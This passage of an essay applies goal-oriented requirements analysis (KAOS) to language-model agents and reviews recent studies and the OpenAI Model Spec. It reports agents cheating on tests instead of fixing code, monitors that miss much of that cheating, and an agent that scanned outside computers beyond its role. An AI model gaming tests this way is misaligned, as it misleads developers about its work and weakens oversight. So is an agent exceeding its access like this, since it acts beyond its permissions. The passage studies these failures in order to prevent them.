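The first leaf goal is also over-ideal. If the developer mistakenly writes a test that expects 14:00 in Brussels, no correct program can pass. The goal can be weakened so that either the tests pass or the language-model agent reports why they should not. The weakened goal has the form C ⇒ ◇T ∨ ◇E and is essentially the option that reduced GPT-5's cheating to 9%. It also gives the developer a new leaf goal of reading the reports, because otherwise a language-model agent could meet the weakened goal by objecting to every difficult test.

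None of this required temporal logic, and an experienced programmer might have listed the same three failures. But the analysis also reveals the hidden assumption, is a reminder that the list may be incomplete, and gives a reason to include a remedy that works for unknown causes.

### Does KAOS suit language-model agents?

Yu and Zhao (2026) argue in *4D-ARE* that goal-oriented methods need adapting for language-model agents. They say these methods assume consistent agent behavior, treat obstacles as exceptions, and produce specifications for code. Language-model agents, by contrast, are probabilistic, need prohibitions as primary constraints, and take their instructions from a prompt.

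KAOS can accommodate agents that behave randomly. Many of its examples involve crews who get lost or participants who forget meetings, and later versions give goals a required success rate. The harder part is estimating how often an agent will succeed. GPT-5's cheating rate on the short tasks ranged from 1% to 92% depending on the prompt, so an estimate applies only to a particular model, prompt and kind of task, and has to be measured again when any of these changes.

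KAOS also has prohibitions, called Avoid goals. Yu and Zhao convert obstacles into a list of things the language-model agent must not do, but prohibition is only one way to resolve an obstacle. If last month's sales figures are missing, no rule about the agent's conduct will supply them. A prohibition is also hard to check for gaps if it has no parent goal. In their bank example, the agent must not make recommendations about anyone's employment. If the purpose is to leave employment decisions to managers, the agent could defeat it by ranking the weakest staff without recommending anything.

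The objection about prompts is stronger, since KAOS does not explain how to word one. But goal models have always included agents that nobody programs. Like the written procedures for an ambulance crew, a prompt describes what an agent should do but does not guarantee that the agent will do it.

Yu and Zhao developed their method after a language-model agent, asked why a region had met only 80% of its target, listed more figures instead of explaining the shortfall. They interview experts about which results matter, what causes them and what the agent may say, then turn the answers into a prompt. They tried the method at a commercial bank that reviews more than 200 relationship managers in 15 branches. The interviews produced 12 questions for the agent to monitor, and the prompt had about 200 lines. Connecting the data took 60% of the effort, and writing the prohibitions took 5%.

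On 20 constructed queries, the average number of causes per answer rose from 1.5 with a short general prompt to 4.2 with the new one, and the number of forbidden statements fell from 2.1 to 0.1. A single rater did the counting, and Yu and Zhao call the results preliminary. The new prompt tells the agent to trace causes, so the higher count shows mainly that the agent followed instructions. Nobody tested whether the causes were right. In one answer, the agent called infrequent customer visits the "primary driver" of weak growth. That claim rests on a causal chain the experts had supplied, and because the chain is a set of domain assumptions, it would be a good subject for obstacle analysis.

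### Discovering requirements by running the agent

Developers often learn what they need from a language-model agent only after watching it fail. In *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States. From the interviews they built a theory called BARD (Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery), in which a team works out roughly what it needs, builds an agent, evaluates its behaviour, and turns the failures into new requirements. Repeating this loop gradually turns vague wishes into criteria for acceptable behaviour.

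One interviewee's language-model agent was supposed to analyse logs of computer activity, but it took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing programs to scan computers outside the organisation. The interviewee proposed a hard rewrite of the prompt. In KAOS terms, the team had found an obstacle from a counterexample and could now add an Avoid goal.

Cannavale and colleagues identify four tensions that drive the loop:

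- A prompt is both a requirement and part of the implementation.
- Tighter control reduces the flexibility that made a language model attractive.
- The client decides whether to accept what the technical team has built.
- A fixed specification competes with requirements that emerge from failures.

Not every project needs the loop, as one participant described a small project whose initial specification proved nearly right. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not examine prompts or observe teams at work. Six participants later reviewed the theory and agreed with it, but their agreement does not show that the loop produces better systems than more analysis at the start would.

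The paper also directly challenges KAOS by claiming that prompts and tool descriptions, rather than goal hierarchies, shape the behaviour of these agents. This claim comes from its review of earlier work, although many interviewees did say that the requirements are in the prompt. The claim describes the mechanism correctly, but goal hierarchies did not directly shape the behaviour of the London ambulance crews either, since they never saw a goal tree. A goal model affects an agent through the instructions, tools and permissions that people derive from it.

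The more serious problem is that two prompts can express almost the same goals and have very different effects. Zhong and colleagues compared prompts that all told the model to implement the specification and leave the tests alone, yet cheating rates differed enormously. A goal model would not have predicted that. Analysts can use a goal model to decide what the prompt should achieve and which failures to test for, but they need the loop to find out whether the wording works.

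### An experiment on explicit specifications

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether writing down more requirements before prompting a model improves the code it generates. They had 72 people with some training in requirements engineering use ChatGPT-4o for one of two small programming tasks, such as suggesting free times for a meeting. A third could start prompting immediately. Another third first filled in a short template with fields for the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The remaining third filled in a longer template that also covered invariants (properties that must always hold), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties.

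The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program:

| Written before prompting | Average tests failed | Invariant tests failed | Tests failed through unsupported assumptions | Error in predicted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing required | 21.54 | 93% | 58% | 23 points too high |
| Short template | 19.67 | 85% | 50% | 6 points too high |
| Full template | 11.38 | 31% | 24% | 22 points too low |

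The full template nearly halved the number of failures, whereas the short one made little difference. The difference among the three groups was highly significant in a simple comparison. In a more cautious model that accounted for the task, the estimated reduction was similar but not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). Even with the full template, only one of 24 programs passed every test.

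This is encouraging for obstacle analysis because several fields in the full template are about what could go wrong. However, the experiment did not include goal models, and its design favours the full template. The hidden tests covered categories that are also headings in that template, such as invariants, edge cases and tie-breaking. They included "plausible domain rules" as well as stated ones, so a participant who chose a different sensible rule could fail. People with the full template also had to think harder before they started, which Onagh and Nayebi accept may explain part of the effect.

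The experiment is less informative about which kinds of requirement matter most. Programs did better when the specification included invariants or forbidden behaviour and worse when it included acceptance criteria. But acceptance criteria appear in the short template and not in the published version of the full one, so they may be associated with worse results only because programs written from the short template did worse.

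Participants then received a new requirement, such as a ban on Friday meetings starting after 15:00. Previously correct behaviour broke in four of the 24 programs from the full-template group and two from each of the other groups, too few to support a conclusion. Onagh and Nayebi write that explicit specifications improved people's judgement of the code. The specifications did eliminate overconfidence, which is usually the worse error for safety, but the full-template group underestimated its programs by almost as much as the first group overestimated theirs.

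ChatGPT-4o is now old, and newer models may infer unstated rules more successfully, but they still can't determine which of two reasonable rules a particular user wants.

### Deriving constraints and enforcing them

Research on language-model agents has focused far more on testing than on requirements. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) reviews 355 papers, of which 215 deal with testing and assurance and only 26 with requirements. Researchers had directly evaluated 20 of the 26 contributions on requirements, but none reached the survey's highest evidence level.

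The best-tested methods enforce constraints that someone has already supplied. One program monitors an agent's actions and checks them against rules in temporal logic, such as a requirement to obtain authorisation before a large transaction. Another pauses an action when information or approval is missing. In a simulated personnel department, it would not process a bonus without the employee's name, the amount and a justification. Ge and colleagues point out that these experiments do not show whether the rules were right.

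The closest work to obstacle analysis in the survey is an adaptation of STPA by Doshi and colleagues. Developers identify the people an agent may affect, ask what each could lose, and work back to the behaviour that would cause the loss. For an agent that manages a calendar, this leads to rules that the agent must not put unrelated private information in emails and must notify attendees after a change. A model checker confirmed that the rules work on short sequences of actions. Doshi and colleagues have not yet tested the method with developers or in real workflows.

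Ge and colleagues also found little evidence on whether methods for gathering requirements cover everyone's needs, or whether the people concerned agree on the result.

### Limits that better specifications do not remove

Programmers can test an ordinary program against its requirements and sometimes prove that it complies. Assigning a goal to a language-model agent does not guarantee that the agent will do what the goal requires, even if the goal is realisable. It is safer to treat an instruction to such an agent as an assumption, even when the agent is part of the product, and to look for obstacles to it.

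Developers can turn some of these assumptions into requirements on ordinary software. A payment system can refuse transfers that lack approval, and file permissions can block edits to the tests. But this works only for conditions that the software can monitor. File permissions cannot reveal, for example, whether a program finds the hour by a legitimate method.

Open-ended tasks cause a different problem, because nobody has described the domain. The meeting scheduler deals with participants, calendars and time zones, but a request to "look after my correspondence" could involve almost any subject, so no analyst can state in advance all the domain properties that regression would need. The bank avoided this by restricting its agent to 12 questions.

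Analysts can partly compensate by starting with the agent's tools and permissions and asking how each could defeat a goal. For the log-analysis agent, asking why it could reach computers outside the organisation might have exposed the problem before anyone ran it. This becomes harder when an agent can write and run its own programs, since it then controls nearly everything its computer can reach.

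A capable agent may also find a case that nobody listed. Unlike the adversary behind an anti-goal, it need not aim to preserve the defect. It may keep trying methods until the tests pass, and if one of them leaves the defect in place, the result is much the same as an attack. Making the tests read-only still leaves other ways to pass them without fixing the defect. A case under O\* that would otherwise be rare can therefore become common.

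More capable models generally cheated more on the larger tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, but the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Developers cannot rely on catching every case afterwards. When Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in records of the attempts, the monitors detected only 42–65% of it on the larger tasks.

### Stating values instead of listing cases

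Another approach is to tell a model what people care about and rely on its judgement when their instructions do not cover a situation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, takes this approach further than the company's earlier guidance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, now has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants models to "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions do not address.

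OpenAI's Model Spec limits how far a model may act on its own judgement. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that models should follow this chain of command and not pursue the benefit of humanity on their own. A goal model similarly divides responsibility among agents.

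Stating values covers O\*, which no list of prohibitions can do. A model that is faithful to the developer's intent would not return an object that equals everything, even if nobody had imagined that trick. The developer can use the parent goal in KAOS for the same purpose by including it in the prompt, asking for correct invitations and mentioning the tests only as a way to check them.

A model can misjudge what people intend. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI acknowledges two opposite dangers. A model that follows instructions literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI says the model should point out consequences the user has overlooked and leave the decision to the user.

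Mowshowitz considers the new document similar in substance to the old one and still a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character. He also points out that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. This matters for checking a model's behaviour, because evaluators can determine whether a test file has changed but may disagree about whether an agent acted with care.

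Values are also no easier to enforce than goals. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. The *BAITBENCH* results suggest why training matters, because when an agent submits work it has recognised as invalid, the main problem is not a missing description of what people want.

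Suppose the language-model agent in the scheduler example notices that the developer has mistakenly entered 14:00 for Brussels in a test. Following the request literally would make the scheduler produce the wrong hour. If the agent relies entirely on its own judgement, it corrects the test without asking, and it could be mistaken about what the developer meant. Under the Model Spec, it should point out the problem and let the developer decide, which the weakened goal also allows.
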